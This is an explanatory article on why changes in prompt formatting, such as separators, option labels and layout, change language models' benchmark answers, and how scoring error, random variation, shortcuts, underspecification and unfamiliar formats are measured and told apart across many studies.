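# Why formatting changes a language model's answers: shallow shortcuts, lost knowledge, unclear tasks or unfamiliar formats

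## What it means for an answer to depend on formatting

A large language model is a computer program that continues a given text, called the prompt, by calculating which piece of text is likely to come next. People get answers from it by writing prompts that an answer would naturally follow. Researchers test these models on benchmarks, which are large collections of questions with known answers, and report accuracy, the share of questions that a model gets right. Accuracy should depend on the questions and the model, but sometimes it also depends on formatting, such as whether a colon or a dash follows the word "Answer" or whether the options are labeled with letters or numerals.

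Format sensitivity is a change in a model's answers or accuracy when a prompt's format changes but its meaning does not. The format is the prompt's layout, meaning its separators, spacing, casing, option labels and order of options. Format sensitivity matters because people read benchmark scores as evidence of what a model can do. If a model answers correctly after a colon and wrongly after a dash, it may never have understood the question, but the difference could also have other causes, which arise at different points between the prompt and the recorded score.

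Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, illustrate a change of labels with a toy question about which of two words comes first in a scrap of text. In a slightly simplified form, one version looks like this:

```
Which word appears first, A or B?
Over the lazy dog
(A): lazy; (B): dog
Answer:
```

The other version changes the labels, in the options and in the instruction alike:

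```
Which word appears first, I or II?
Over the lazy dog
(I): lazy; (II): dog
Answer:
```

Anyone who can answer the first can answer the second. The correct reply is A in one and I in the other, and both stand for "lazy".

### From prompt to score

A language model works on numbers, so a separate piece of software, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that current tokenizers keep common words whole and break rarer ones into parts. Spaces and line breaks are tokenized too. Many models for programming, for example, treat a line break followed by a tab as a single token, according to *What is model evaluation about?*, a guide by Open Evals, an evaluation team at the company Hugging Face. Replacing the tab with a space gives the model a different sequence of numbers,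 even though a human reader sees only a gap.

The model uses this sequence to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce text, the software picks one token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. The colon after "Answer" goes through the same computation as the word "lazy", so any edit to format or content can shift the probabilities a little. It is less clear why some formatting edits shift them enough to change the answer.

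How a model continues a question depends on its training. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. A base model has no particular tendency to answer questions, and after one exam question it may well write another. Developers then usually train it further on instructions paired with good responses, and adjust it towards responses that people prefer. This produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chat services. An instruction-tuned model has its own template, a set of markers that show where the user's text begins and ends. An evaluator who leaves out the template is testing the model on input unlike its later training.

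Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that a base model can have difficulty inferring the intended task from a short prompt alone. The usual remedy is a few-shot prompt, which includes a few solved examples before the question, whereas a zero-shot prompt has none. The examples convey the task and show what a reply should look like, for instance a single letter.

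The last step is a scoring rule that turns the model's output into right or wrong. Under log-likelihood scoring, the model writes nothing. The evaluator lists the permitted options, computes how probable the model finds each one as a continuation of the prompt, and takes the most probable as the model's answer. For an option $a_i$ made of several tokens, after a prompt $x$, the score is the sum

$$\ell_i = \sum_j \log P(a_i^j \mid x,\, a_i^1, \dots, a_i^{j-1}),$$

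where $a_i^j$ is the option's $j$-th token. Every extra token can only lower the sum, so long options start at a disadvantage. Qian and colleagues describe two common corrections: dividing the score by the option's length in characters, and subtracting the log-probability that the option has without the question in front of it.

Suppose that after the lettered version of the toy question, the model gives A a probability of 0.03 and B a probability of 0.02, with the remaining 0.95 spread over other tokens. Log-likelihood scoring picks A because it is the more probable of the two, and marks the question right. If the Roman version reverses the two figures, each probability changes by one percentage point, and the score for the question drops from 1 to 0. This is an item-level flip, a change from right to wrong or wrong to right on a single question. Average accuracy can hide such flips because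 a flip in one direction cancels a flip in the other.

Roman numerals can also bias the scoring if the tokenizer splits II into two I tokens. The probability of II is then the probability of I multiplied by the probability of a second I after it, so it can never exceed the probability of I alone. Without a correction for length, log-likelihood scoring would favour option I on every question, regardless of what the model had computed about the sentence.

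The alternative is free generation, in which the model writes a reply and the evaluator compares it with the correct answer. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, which gives one fixed output per prompt. Random sampling draws each token according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can yield A on one run and B on the next. The comparison can be crude. Sclar and colleagues check whether the output begins with the expected answer, ignoring differences in casing and spacing. This check rejects "The first word is lazy" even when "lazy" is correct, and a careless version would accept II when the answer is I. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) proposes a more flexible method. The model answers without seeing any options, and a second language model judges whether the reply matches a reference answer.

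Evaluators cannot always choose the scoring rule, because log-likelihood scoring requires probabilities that are unavailable for many commercial models. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics questions, uses log-likelihood scoring for models with public weights and free generation for the rest. Two scores from the same benchmark may therefore have been measured in different ways.

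### When a format change means nothing

Calling a format change meaningless requires a standard for when two formats are equivalent. Sclar and colleagues define one with a grammar. A prompt format consists of fields, such as "Passage" followed by some text, and two formats are equivalent if they have the same fields in the same arrangement with the same descriptive words. The separator after the word, the spacing, the casing and the style of numbering may vary. Replacing "Passage" with "Text" does not produce an equivalent format, since a synonym might shift the meaning. If the options change from letters to numerals, the instruction has to change with them, as in the toy question.

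Formats count as equivalent when they mean the same thing to human readers. Sclar and colleagues describe their formats this way, though they acknowledge that people are more likely to use some than others. A double colon, for example, is clear but fairly odd. Punctuation can also be ambiguous. A full stop between a passage and the word "Answer" may belong to the passage or to the format, and a format that adds a semicolon can put it right next to the passage's full stop.

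Labels are a harder case because they can carry information. Suppose a question asks how many moons a planet has, and the options are "(1) 2" and "(2) 1". A reply of "2" could mean the second option or the number two. Letters would avoid this ambiguity, so changing the labels from letters to numerals makes the question less clear to any reader.

Reordering the options is also a doubtful case of a formatting change, because it keeps the question and the set of possible answers the same but changes what "B" refers to, and so which output is correct. A model that replies "B" to both orders has given two different answers, so evaluators have to compare the content behind the labels to tell whether the answer changed. Order is still part of the format, but varying it demands more of the model than replacing a colon with a dash.

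Some changes that look like formatting also change the task. Qian and colleagues distinguish the lettered form of a multiple-choice question from a cloze form, in which the prompt contains only the question and the evaluator scores the full text of each answer as a continuation. A hybrid form lists the answers without labels and again scores their full text. Because these forms give the model different information and require it to do different things, a difference in accuracy between them is weaker evidence of sensitivity to layout alone.

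### Competence, performance and shortcuts

Saying that a model could have answered correctly in another format distinguishes having an ability from using it. The classic version of this distinction comes from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky defined competence as a speaker's knowledge of a language and performance as how the speaker uses it in actual situations. Real speech is full of false starts and sentences that change course halfway, but Chomsky did not take these as proof that the speaker lacks the grammar, since memory limits and distraction also affect speech. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an idealised speaker free of such interference.

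That definition depends on the idea of knowledge, and whether a language model knows anything is disputed. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) avoids this dispute by defining performance and competence in terms of behaviour and computation. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student does well on an exam by cheating, or a well-prepared student panics and does badly.

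Whether a model counts as competent depends on which prompts qualify as "ideal conditions". If any prompt could qualify, a prompt that contains the answer would establish competence, which is absurd. A reasonable reading allows help only with what is incidental to the task, but that requires deciding what the task is. In the toy question, tracking the order of words is surely part of the task. Replying in Roman numerals looks like an auxiliary task demand, something the test requires that is not part of the ability being tested.

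A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the usual inputs for the wrong reason. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* uses the word for ways of answering a multiple-choice question from the options alone. The toy question has a shortcut too. English adjectives usually come before their nouns, so a model could pick "lazy" over "dog" because "lazy" is the adjective. The same rule would give the right answer for "brown" and "fox" in "the quick brown fox", but the wrong one for "the dog is lazy", because it ignores the order of the words, which is what the question is about.

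A strange method isn't necessarily a shortcut. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of addition. A model that used a general procedure would be competent at adding, even if no human adds that way, but one that had only memorised a table of sums would not, because it would fail on new numbers.

### The candidate explanations

Scoring error and random variation have to be ruled out before a change in answers can support any claim about the model's abilities. In a scoring error, the model's answer is fine but the software misreads it, as with the reply in a full sentence. Random variation arises when the software samples the model's tokens, so that some answers differ between two runs of the same prompt. The amount of change between such runs is the noise floor, and a difference between formats needs an explanation only if it exceeds that floor.

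Four explanations then remain. According to the underspecification explanation, the prompt does not make clear which task its writer means, and the format leads the model towards one interpretation. For example, without its instruction line, the toy question could just as well be an exercise in spotting adjectives.

According to the unfamiliar-format explanation, the model does worse on formats that are rare or absent in its training data. The cause lies in training and takes effect when the model processes the prompt. Performance can drop even when the task is entirely clear.

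The shortcut explanation concerns the next stage, the computation that selects an answer. On this account, the model relies on surface cues that usually accompany the right answer, and a new format disturbs those cues. The explanation only works for cues that the format change affects. Changing the option labels from letters to numerals would disrupt a habit of choosing option A, but it wouldn't affect the adjective rule.

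The performance explanation applies to the last step, between the solution and the reply. The model can solve the task, but something apart from that ability stops it from giving the answer. For example, it might compute that "lazy" comes first and then fail to convert "lazy" into "I".

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A format that is rare in training may also leave the task unclear, and its unfamiliarity may be why the model fails to convert its answer into a label. A model may have both a general method and a cruder one for the same task, and the format may affect which one it uses. Answers to two questions in the same benchmark can change for unrelated reasons. Only the shortcut explanation casts doubt on the model's correct answers as well as its mistakes. Whether unstable answers are enough to show that a model relies on shortcuts, and therefore lacks understanding,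 is a separate question.

People who reject that inference often say that format effects are just noise, but the word has two meanings. Noise can be random variation, which differs from run to run and shrinks as more runs are averaged. It can also be a systematic effect unrelated to the ability being tested, like faint printing on an exam paper, which lowers the same candidates' marks every time they sit it. Averaging more runs doesn't remove this second kind. Repeated runs of an unchanged prompt can show how much of an effect is random, but they can't show that a repeatable effect is noise. Calling it noise assumes that the model has the ability and the format only keeps the model from showing it, which is one of the things in dispute.

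## How large the effect is and how it is measured

To find out how much formatting matters in general, researchers need a large set of formats with the same meaning and a number that summarises how accuracy varies across them. A single pair of prompts, like the two versions of the toy question, can show only that formatting matters. Sclar and colleagues provided both the formats and the summary number in 2023 with a tool called FormatSpread, and several later studies report the same measure.

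### How FormatSpread works

FormatSpread starts from a task's original format and generates alternatives with the grammar that defines equivalent formats. In symbols, each field of a format is

$$f(d)\; s\; \langle \text{text} \rangle,$$

where $d$ is the descriptor (a word such as "Passage"), $s$ is the separator and $f$ is a function that changes only the casing. A spacing string, such as a comma or a line break, joins one field to the next. Lists of options have two further settings: the style of numbering (Arabic numerals, letters or Roman numerals) and the wrapper around each number, as in (A), [A] or A). A format is one choice for every setting. The grammar can produce both of these, for example:

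```
Passage: {text} || Answer: {text}
```

```
PASSAGE - {text}
ANSWER - {text}
```

The grammar rules out some combinations that would look odd to any reader. For instance, a format can have a line break between a descriptor and its text only if it also has one between fields. Separators that match in the original format must also change together. Sclar and colleagues confirmed that the grammar could generate the formats of more than 100 existing tasks, to check that it covers formats people really use.

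The summary number is the spread. If $a_i$ is a model's accuracy on a task under format $i$, then

$$\text{spread} = \max_i a_i - \min_i a_i.$$

The spread between the best and worst formats depends only on those two results, and it can grow but not shrink as an evaluator adds formats. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 formats to 20 would raise the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. Spreads over 10 and 320 formats therefore aren't comparable, even for the same model. The standard deviation uses every format, so it is a better guide to the variation an evaluator should expect when picking a format at random.

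Finding the true best and worst of 320 formats by testing each one on 1,000 questions would take 320,000 runs of the model for each task. A smaller test of 51,200 runs, divided equally, allows 160 questions per format. With that few questions, a format with a true accuracy of 50% will often score four points too high or too low, so the format with the highest score may have come first by chance.

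FormatSpread instead concentrates its budget on the formats that still look like candidates. It uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing among options when each trial costs something and reveals only a little. For each format $i$, the program records the number of questions tried, $N_i$, and the number answered correctly, $S_i$. It then repeats three steps:

1. For every format, draw a plausible accuracy at random from the distribution $\text{Beta}(\alpha_i + S_i,\ \beta_i + N_i - S_i)$.
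2. Take the format with the highest draw and test it on a small batch of new questions.
3. Update that format's counts.

A format with few trials has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw and another trial, while a format with many wrong answers rarely does. The constants $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ set a starting guess, centred on the original format's accuracy. Halfway through the budget, the program keeps its counts but starts looking for the worst format by choosing the lowest draw.

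With 51,200 runs, the spread between the two formats that Thompson sampling picked was within 1 point of the true spread, whereas dividing the runs equally gave an error of 4 points. The method needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose internals are private. Running it on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost less than $10 per task on average.

### The results from 2023

Sclar and colleagues took 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. Nineteen were multiple-choice and 34 were text classification tasks. For each task, they kept the solved examples in the prompt and their order the same, so that only the format varied.

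The tests of the open models, from the LLaMA-2 and Falcon families, used ten sampled formats per task and log-likelihood scoring. The median spread was a modest 7.5 points, but in every LLaMA-2 setting a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points. The largest spread was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, which has 13 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts). The effect persisted with larger models, more solved examples and instruction tuning.

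GPT-3.5 was probably a good deal less sensitive to formatting than the open models, although its median spread of 6.4 points was close to their 7.5. Its maximum spread was 56 points. Two differences in how GPT-3.5 was measured tend to increase its spread. Sclar and colleagues searched over 320 formats, and they checked the beginning of the model's written output because its full probabilities were unavailable. On the open models, checking the written output gave median spreads between 12 and 28 points, even with ten formats. LLaMA-2-70B is a closer comparison because it went through the same search over 320 formats, though with log-likelihood scoring. Its median spread was 17.1 points and its maximum was 88.

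The choice of format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points under one format, the loser won by at least 2 points under another format about 14% of the time. In three-quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so an evaluator who had seen only one of them would have had no reason to doubt it.

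### Two colons and 78 points

The most striking case is a task in which the model reads a short passage and says whether the stereotype in it concerns gender, profession, race or religion. Sclar and colleagues use the task, with LLaMA-2-7B, as their opening illustration. In their list of small edits with large effects, one version of the prompt has this format:

```
passage:{text}
 answer:{text}
```

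The other has a space in place of each colon:

```
passage {text}
 answer {text}
```

Accuracy was 4.3% with the colons and 82.6% without them.

The low score is more informative than the size of the gap. Guessing uniformly among the four labels would give a score of about 25%, however common each label was, and on 1,000 questions luck would change that by only a point or two. A score of 4.3% is much too low for guessing, so something in the colon version must have steered the answers systematically towards wrong labels. One possibility is a strong preference for a label that is rarely correct in this dataset. That preference could come from the model, or from the scoring, as when log-likelihood scoring favours "I" over "II" in the toy question.

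The 4.3% is hard to read as a lack of ability, because the order reversed when Sclar and colleagues scored the written output instead. The version with colons, which had scored 4.3%, now got 61.2%, and the version without them got 33.2%. So the result shows that performance depends on format, but which format scores higher depends on how the evaluator extracts the answer.

The size of the effect also depends on the model. Across 320 formats of the same task, LLaMA-2-70B's accuracy ranged from 4% to 84%, while GPT-3.5's stayed between 80% and 85%. The scoring rules again differed, but GPT-3.5 was scored under the one that is usually less forgiving, so its narrow range shows that the task itself doesn't make large swings inevitable.

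### Why there is no best format

Sclar and colleagues found few formatting choices that predict accuracy regardless of the other choices in the prompt, so evaluators cannot solve the problem just by avoiding certain ones, such as colons. They tested LLaMA-2-7B on 31 tasks with 500 random formats each. They counted two choices for the same setting as clearly different if the middle halves of their accuracy distributions did not overlap. The separator after a descriptor made such a difference on 43% of tasks, the style of numbering on 45%, casing on 3%, and the wrapper around option labels on none.

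Yet changing just one setting in a particular format moved accuracy by at least 5 points in about 11% of cases under log-likelihood scoring, and in 24% of cases when the evaluators checked the written output. The same change can raise accuracy in one format and lower it in another.

To test whether edits combine predictably, Sclar and colleagues built paths of three formats, each one edit away from the last, and counted how often accuracy rose at both steps or fell at both steps. If every edit contributed a fixed amount and the two edits changed different settings, this would happen about half the time, since the second step would be as likely to continue the first as to undo it. If the three accuracies were in random order, it would happen a third of the time, because two of the six possible orders run steadily up or down. The actual shares were 32.4% for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6%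 for the others. Knowing that one edit helped is therefore almost no use in predicting whether the next will. However, the test used only 250 questions per format, and measurement error also pushes the share towards a third, so the test could have missed a weaker pattern.

Good formats do not carry over well between models either. When one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also won on LLaMA-2-13B in 57% of cases, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Even between Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the better format was the same in only 61% of cases. Comparing models on the same prompt can therefore be unfair, because the prompt's format may suit one model better.

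Information about a prompt's format reaches the point where the model selects its answer, so the irregular effects do not arise from losing it. Just before LLaMA-2-7B produces its first token, its final hidden layer holds 4,096 numbers that summarise the prompt. Sclar and colleagues compressed these to 100 and trained a classifier to tell which of ten formats the prompt had used. It was right at least 98% of the time on all 31 tasks. This does not show that the format information affects the answer, though there is a hint that it might. The spread tended to be larger when the format was easier to identify from just two numbers, with a correlation of 0.42 in one setting and 0.56 in another.

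### Newer models and single-character separators

All of these models were several generations out of date by 2026. Later studies use different tasks, formats and scoring rules, so comparing their figures with the 7.5 points from 2023 would not show whether sensitivity has fallen. Comparisons within each study are more reliable.

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates the solved examples in a few-shot prompt. They tested instruction-tuned models with 30 characters, including the usual line break, on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (many academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (science) and CommonsenseQA. The table gives each model's spread in accuracy points, with the standard deviation in brackets.

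| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 (3.7) | 5.8 (1.2) | 29.1 (6.7) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 (4.1) | 2.6 (0.6) | 40.0 (9.8) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 (6.0) | 10.5 (1.8) | 16.4 (2.9) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 (5.7) | 1.8 (0.4) | 5.1 (1.0) |

Size alone did not make Llama consistently steadier across formats. On MMLU, the 70-billion-parameter model was slightly steadier than the small one when measured by spread, but slightly less steady when measured by standard deviation. On CommonsenseQA, it was clearly less steady.

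In the table, a single character can account for most of a spread. Gemma's spread of 16.4 points on CommonsenseQA comes almost entirely from the question mark; the other 29 separators lie within 2.4 points of each other. On ARC-Challenge, the outlier is a high score instead. Gemma gets 69.7% with the ordinary line break and between 59% and 62% with every other separator. The 30 characters may not all preserve the meaning equally well, since a question mark between one example's answer and the next example's question is at least strange to read.

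Su and colleagues also report that the choice of separator can put any model in the lead. Their MMLU scores support only a weaker claim. When the three small models all get the same separator, Qwen comes first with 25 of the 30 characters and Gemma with the other five, including the line break. Llama-3.1-8B never comes first, so an evaluator could put it in the lead only by giving its rivals a different separator.

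GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU ranged from 33.0% with a question mark as the separator to 78.6% with an at sign, a spread of 45.6 points. Su and colleagues scored its written replies rather than its probabilities, so this spread is not evidence that GPT-4o is more sensitive than the open models. Without the question mark and the colon, the spread across the other 28 separators is 17.6 points. The exclamation mark was the best separator on MMLU for three of the four open models but the third worst for GPT-4o.

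### Layout in longer prompts

Many real prompts are much longer than a benchmark question and use headings and lists. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) studied codebooks, the instructions that researchers write for people who sort texts into categories. One task was to tell promises from empty talk in messages from an economic experiment, and two others were to judge how many steps of strategic reasoning a message contained. The models were GPT 5.4, the smaller GPT 5.4-nano, and two Qwen 3.5 models with 397 billion and 9 billion parameters. Each model received the same text in five layouts, ranging from headings with bullet points to plain text.

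When the prompt included the full codebook, accuracy differed statistically significantly from the standard layout in only 2 of 48 comparisons. With one-line descriptions of the categories, it differed in 12 of 48, and half of these were from the 9-billion-parameter Qwen. Some changes raised accuracy and others lowered it, so no layout was reliably better. Changing the content had a much larger effect. On one of the reasoning tasks, replacing the one-line descriptions with the full codebook raised GPT 5.4's accuracy from 47% to 81%.

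The share of changes that are significant does not measure the spread in accuracy, and formatting can have an effect even when that share is low. Çelebi and Penczynski counted a change only if chance would produce one as large less than once in a thousand times. In their smallest task, which had 493 messages, a layout switch that turned 36 wrong answers right and 14 right answers wrong would raise accuracy by about 4.5 points and still narrowly miss this threshold. Their result rules out the large swings reported in 2023 for these models and tasks, but not differences of a few points.

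Formatting can again make a large difference when prompts are much longer. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) asked models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to look up facts in a reference work about invented places, guilds and creatures. With prompts of up to about 64,000 tokens, recall was between 98% and 100% in every layout. This is partly a ceiling effect, since near-perfect scores leave little room for a format to help or hurt.

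At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku's recall was 81.7% when the text had headings and bold labels, and 38.3% when Eliav removed that markup but kept the words and line breaks. The markup alone accounts for this 43-point gap. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 did better without markup, scoring 86.7% on the plain text and 66.7% on the marked-up text. Three-quarters of Sonnet's errors on the marked-up text were replies that the information was insufficient, so some of the difference reflects how readily the model answers. Each figure is based on only 20 questions, each asked three times, which is enough to establish a gap as large as Haiku's but not to rank layouts that differ by a few points.

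### Formatting and rewording

Reports of "prompt sensitivity" often combine changes in layout with changes in wording, which may slightly alter the meaning. For example, Eliav also tested a prose version of the reference work, but turning a list into prose requires new words, so the results are weaker evidence about formatting. Instructions about the form of the reply raise a similar problem. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, found average spreads from 2.4 points for one model to 76.3 for another across five prompt templates. The templates asked for different kinds of output, such as a bare answer or a structured record, and much of the variation arose because the scoring software could not read the replies.

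Differences in average accuracy can miss how rewording a prompt affects individual questions. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested rewordings on four models and found that a single wording was rarely the best or the worst for every question. On average, 54% of the variability in results on individual questions came from the combination of a particular wording with a particular question. Two wordings can therefore have the same accuracy even when the model gets many questions right under only one of them. Sadrieh did not test layout on its own, so the study does not establish whether formatting behaves the same way.

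The codebook study tested changes in layout and wording separately. To change the wording, Çelebi and Penczynski translated the instructions into Turkish or German and back into English, which roughly preserved the content. Without solved examples in the prompt, this changed accuracy by less than 1 point for every model. On these tasks, which had detailed instructions, both layout and wording had small effects.

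There is less evidence about alignment evaluations, which test conduct such as honesty or flattery rather than ability, and it concerns wording more than layout. As of mid-2026, some rewordings change these scores more than rerunning the same prompt does. The direction of the change varies between models and tests, and stronger models are not clearly steadier in general.

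## How much is scoring error or random variation

Part of a large spread in scores across formats may come from scoring error and random variation, so the other explanations only have to account for the rest.

### A judge in place of a scoring rule

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring. They tested seven instruction-tuned models, four with public weights and three commercial, on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the templates varied the instruction, the option labels and the requested form of the reply together. For example, one template lists options A to D and asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]", while another numbers the options 1 to 4 and ends with "Response:". Because the templates change more than the layout, large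 effects should be more likely.

Hua and colleagues scored the open models' multiple-choice answers in two ways: by log-likelihood, and by having a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether a written reply matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the twelve templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With Gemini as the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also varied less between templates, and the average correlation between the rankings under two templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Results for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, also became more consistent. Its standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%.

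Gemma's 25% accuracy under the bad templates was no better than guessing, but it hadn't lost the ability to answer these questions, because it answered them correctly when it could write out its answers. This is strong evidence that a 65-point range doesn't mean 65 points of missing knowledge.

The steadier scores under the judge are weaker evidence that scoring was the whole cause, because the two methods differ in more than how they score an answer. The judge reads replies flexibly, but the model also writes its reply before it is scored, and that text affects what the model computes next. After the words "I have chosen option", for example, the next token depends on those words as well as on the question. The scores could be steadier because the judge reads answers better or because letting the model write is a better way to elicit them.

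Scoring the same written replies with both a strict rule and a judge would isolate the effect of the scoring method. Hua and colleagues come close to this on two open-ended benchmarks, where they apply both methods to written replies. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, their rule accepts equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the judge's. On NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, the rule counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference answer is "50 years", and the judge ranked models more consistently. Rule-based scoring apparently need not create sensitivity to formatting, but it can if the rule is crude. Scores can also be unstable when models write their answers freely. Sclar and colleagues found larger spreads when they checked the beginning of the written output than when they used log-likelihoods.

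Hua and colleagues also ran a human check, which complicates their conclusion. For each benchmark, three students graded one model's answers to 50 questions under all twelve templates. Their grades agreed closely with the judge's, so the judge seems reliable. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions were answered either correctly under every template or incorrectly under every template, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, only 52% were. The answers to the other 48% changed between right and wrong at least once, even though people graded them and greedy decoding had removed the random sampling.

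With twelve templates, the result on each question has many chances to change, so this figure exaggerates the difference between any two templates. Judging by the agreement statistics, two templates picked at random disagreed on between 8% and 16% of the GPQA questions, which is much less than half but not negligible. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma's results changed at least once on 14% of the sampled questions, while its overall accuracy hardly moved. Scoring with the judge removed most of the variation in the averages but left a fair amount on individual questions.

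### When the model was about to write something else

Log-likelihood scoring can fail badly because it always returns an answer, even when all the permitted options are improbable. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, propose checking the option mass, the total probability of the tokens that begin the permitted options. In the opening toy question, it was only 0.05.

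In their main experiment, the prompt quotes a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D, and then asks how many of 100 readers would get that question right. The permitted replies are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On one item, the model Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability of almost 1, because it was about to answer the quoted question first. The five permitted replies had a combined probability of about 5 in a trillion. The scorer rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1 and produced an ordinary-looking forecast.

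Across three Qwen3 models, forecasts of which questions a reader would get right were no better than chance. Guo and colleagues then started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". The median total probability on the answer options rose above one half, and the forecasts became better than chance, though still not good.

This was not a formatting experiment, but the same failure could explain some of Gemma's low scores. If a template asks for "I have chosen option B", a reply that follows it begins with "I", so the four letters have little probability at that position. A low option mass suggests that the scores may be unreliable, but doesn't prove it. Guo and colleagues also found a case where the relative probabilities of two very unlikely replies, "True" and "False", still helped indicate whether an answer was correct.

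Older work had already found that a model's first-token probabilities can favour a different option from the one in its written answer. In *My Answer is C* (2024), the two differed in 51.4% of cases for Llama-2-7B-Chat on MMLU. The model's accuracy was 34.9% when scored by the first token and 41.0% when scored by the written answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) adds that written answers were more robust to prompt changes, except in the one model whose first token usually matched its text, where both methods were about equally robust. That exception suggests that first-token scoring was less stable because the first token often didn't match the model's written answer, rather than because writing generally makes answers more stable, although one model is weak evidence.

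### Replies that the software cannot read

Free generation has its own failure, which is that the software may find no answer in the reply. Mehta measured this separately from accuracy. Parseability is the share of replies from which the scoring software can extract an answer, and the Parseability Sensitivity Index is the difference between the best and worst template on that measure:

$$\text{PSI} = \max_f P_f - \min_f P_f,$$

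where $P_f$ is the parseability under template $f$. The Format Sensitivity Index is the same calculation for accuracy, so it is the spread under another name.

The two indices rose and fell together across the four models. Parseability varied by an average of 96.9 points for Phi-4, which had the largest average spread in accuracy, and by 0.3 points for Qwen-2.5-72B, which had the smallest. One template asked for a JSON object, a standard structured record, and prohibited markdown, a simple markup language. Phi-4 nevertheless began 85.3% of these replies with the markdown symbols that open a code block. The software could read 2.8% of the replies, and the recorded accuracy was 0.7%.

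Mehta also fitted a regression that allowed for differences between models, tasks and templates. A 10-point fall in parseability was associated with a fall of about 8 points in accuracy. Part of this relation comes from the scoring itself, because the software counts every unreadable reply as wrong. The regression shows that unreadable replies account for much of the spread, but not how many of them contained the right answer. Mehta also capped replies at 24 tokens, so some may have ended before they reached an answer.

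Not all of this is scoring error. Phi-4 broke an explicit instruction, which matters to anyone who builds software on the model, but that failure has little to do with whether Phi-4 knew the answers. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025) offers a simple way to separate instruction-following from knowledge, which is to report, alongside accuracy, the share of replies that don't begin with a valid option. This kind of format failure can have lowered accuracy by at most that share.

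### Flips that cancel out

Even with no scoring errors, a model's answers can change between runs. Mehta ran every prompt five times, and in 42.3% of cases the same model gave more than one answer to the same question under the same template.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions once with a colon after "Answer" and once with a dash, with these results:

| | Right with the dash | Wrong with the dash |
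|---|---|---|
| **Right with the colon** | 60 | 10 |
| **Wrong with the colon** | 10 | 20 |

Accuracy is 70% both times, so the spread is zero, but 20 of the 100 questions switched between right and wrong, ten in each direction. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) calls this total change "churn", here 20%, to distinguish it from the net change in accuracy.

Random variation alone could produce the 20 flips. Suppose a model ignores the separator completely, always gets the same 50 questions right and the same 10 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 40. On average, two runs of this model would give exactly the table above, even if both runs used the colon.

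The same problem affects *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on prompts with typos, extra spaces, added line breaks, rewordings and similar edits. It split the variance in correctness into one part from differences in difficulty between questions and another from the same question going right under one prompt and wrong under another. The second part made up roughly half of the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. However, each prompt was run only once, so random variation counts as an effect of the prompt. The model that ignores the separator would score about 24% on this measure with two prompts and close to 48% with many. Romanou and colleagues therefore call their figures an upper bound. They ran Claude at a temperature of zero, which amounts to greedy decoding, so its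 figure probably contains less noise.

In practice, greedy decoding does not remove all the noise. Computers round the numbers they store, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. On a shared server, that order depends on which other requests it is processing. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a change in the last digit can change which one the model picks, and one different word can lead a long calculation to a different answer.

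In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) measured how often this happens with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 3,380 questions. With greedy decoding, restarting the software and changing nothing else altered 24.6% of the texts and flipped 1.4% of the graded results. Sending the same requests in a different order flipped 1.7%. The flip rate was about 6% on hard mathematics problems with long solutions, but below half a percent on MMLU. With special software that fixes the order of the arithmetic, every text was identical. If Gemma's results vary by a similar amount, this variation can't explain most of the changes that Hua and colleagues' graders saw on GPQA.

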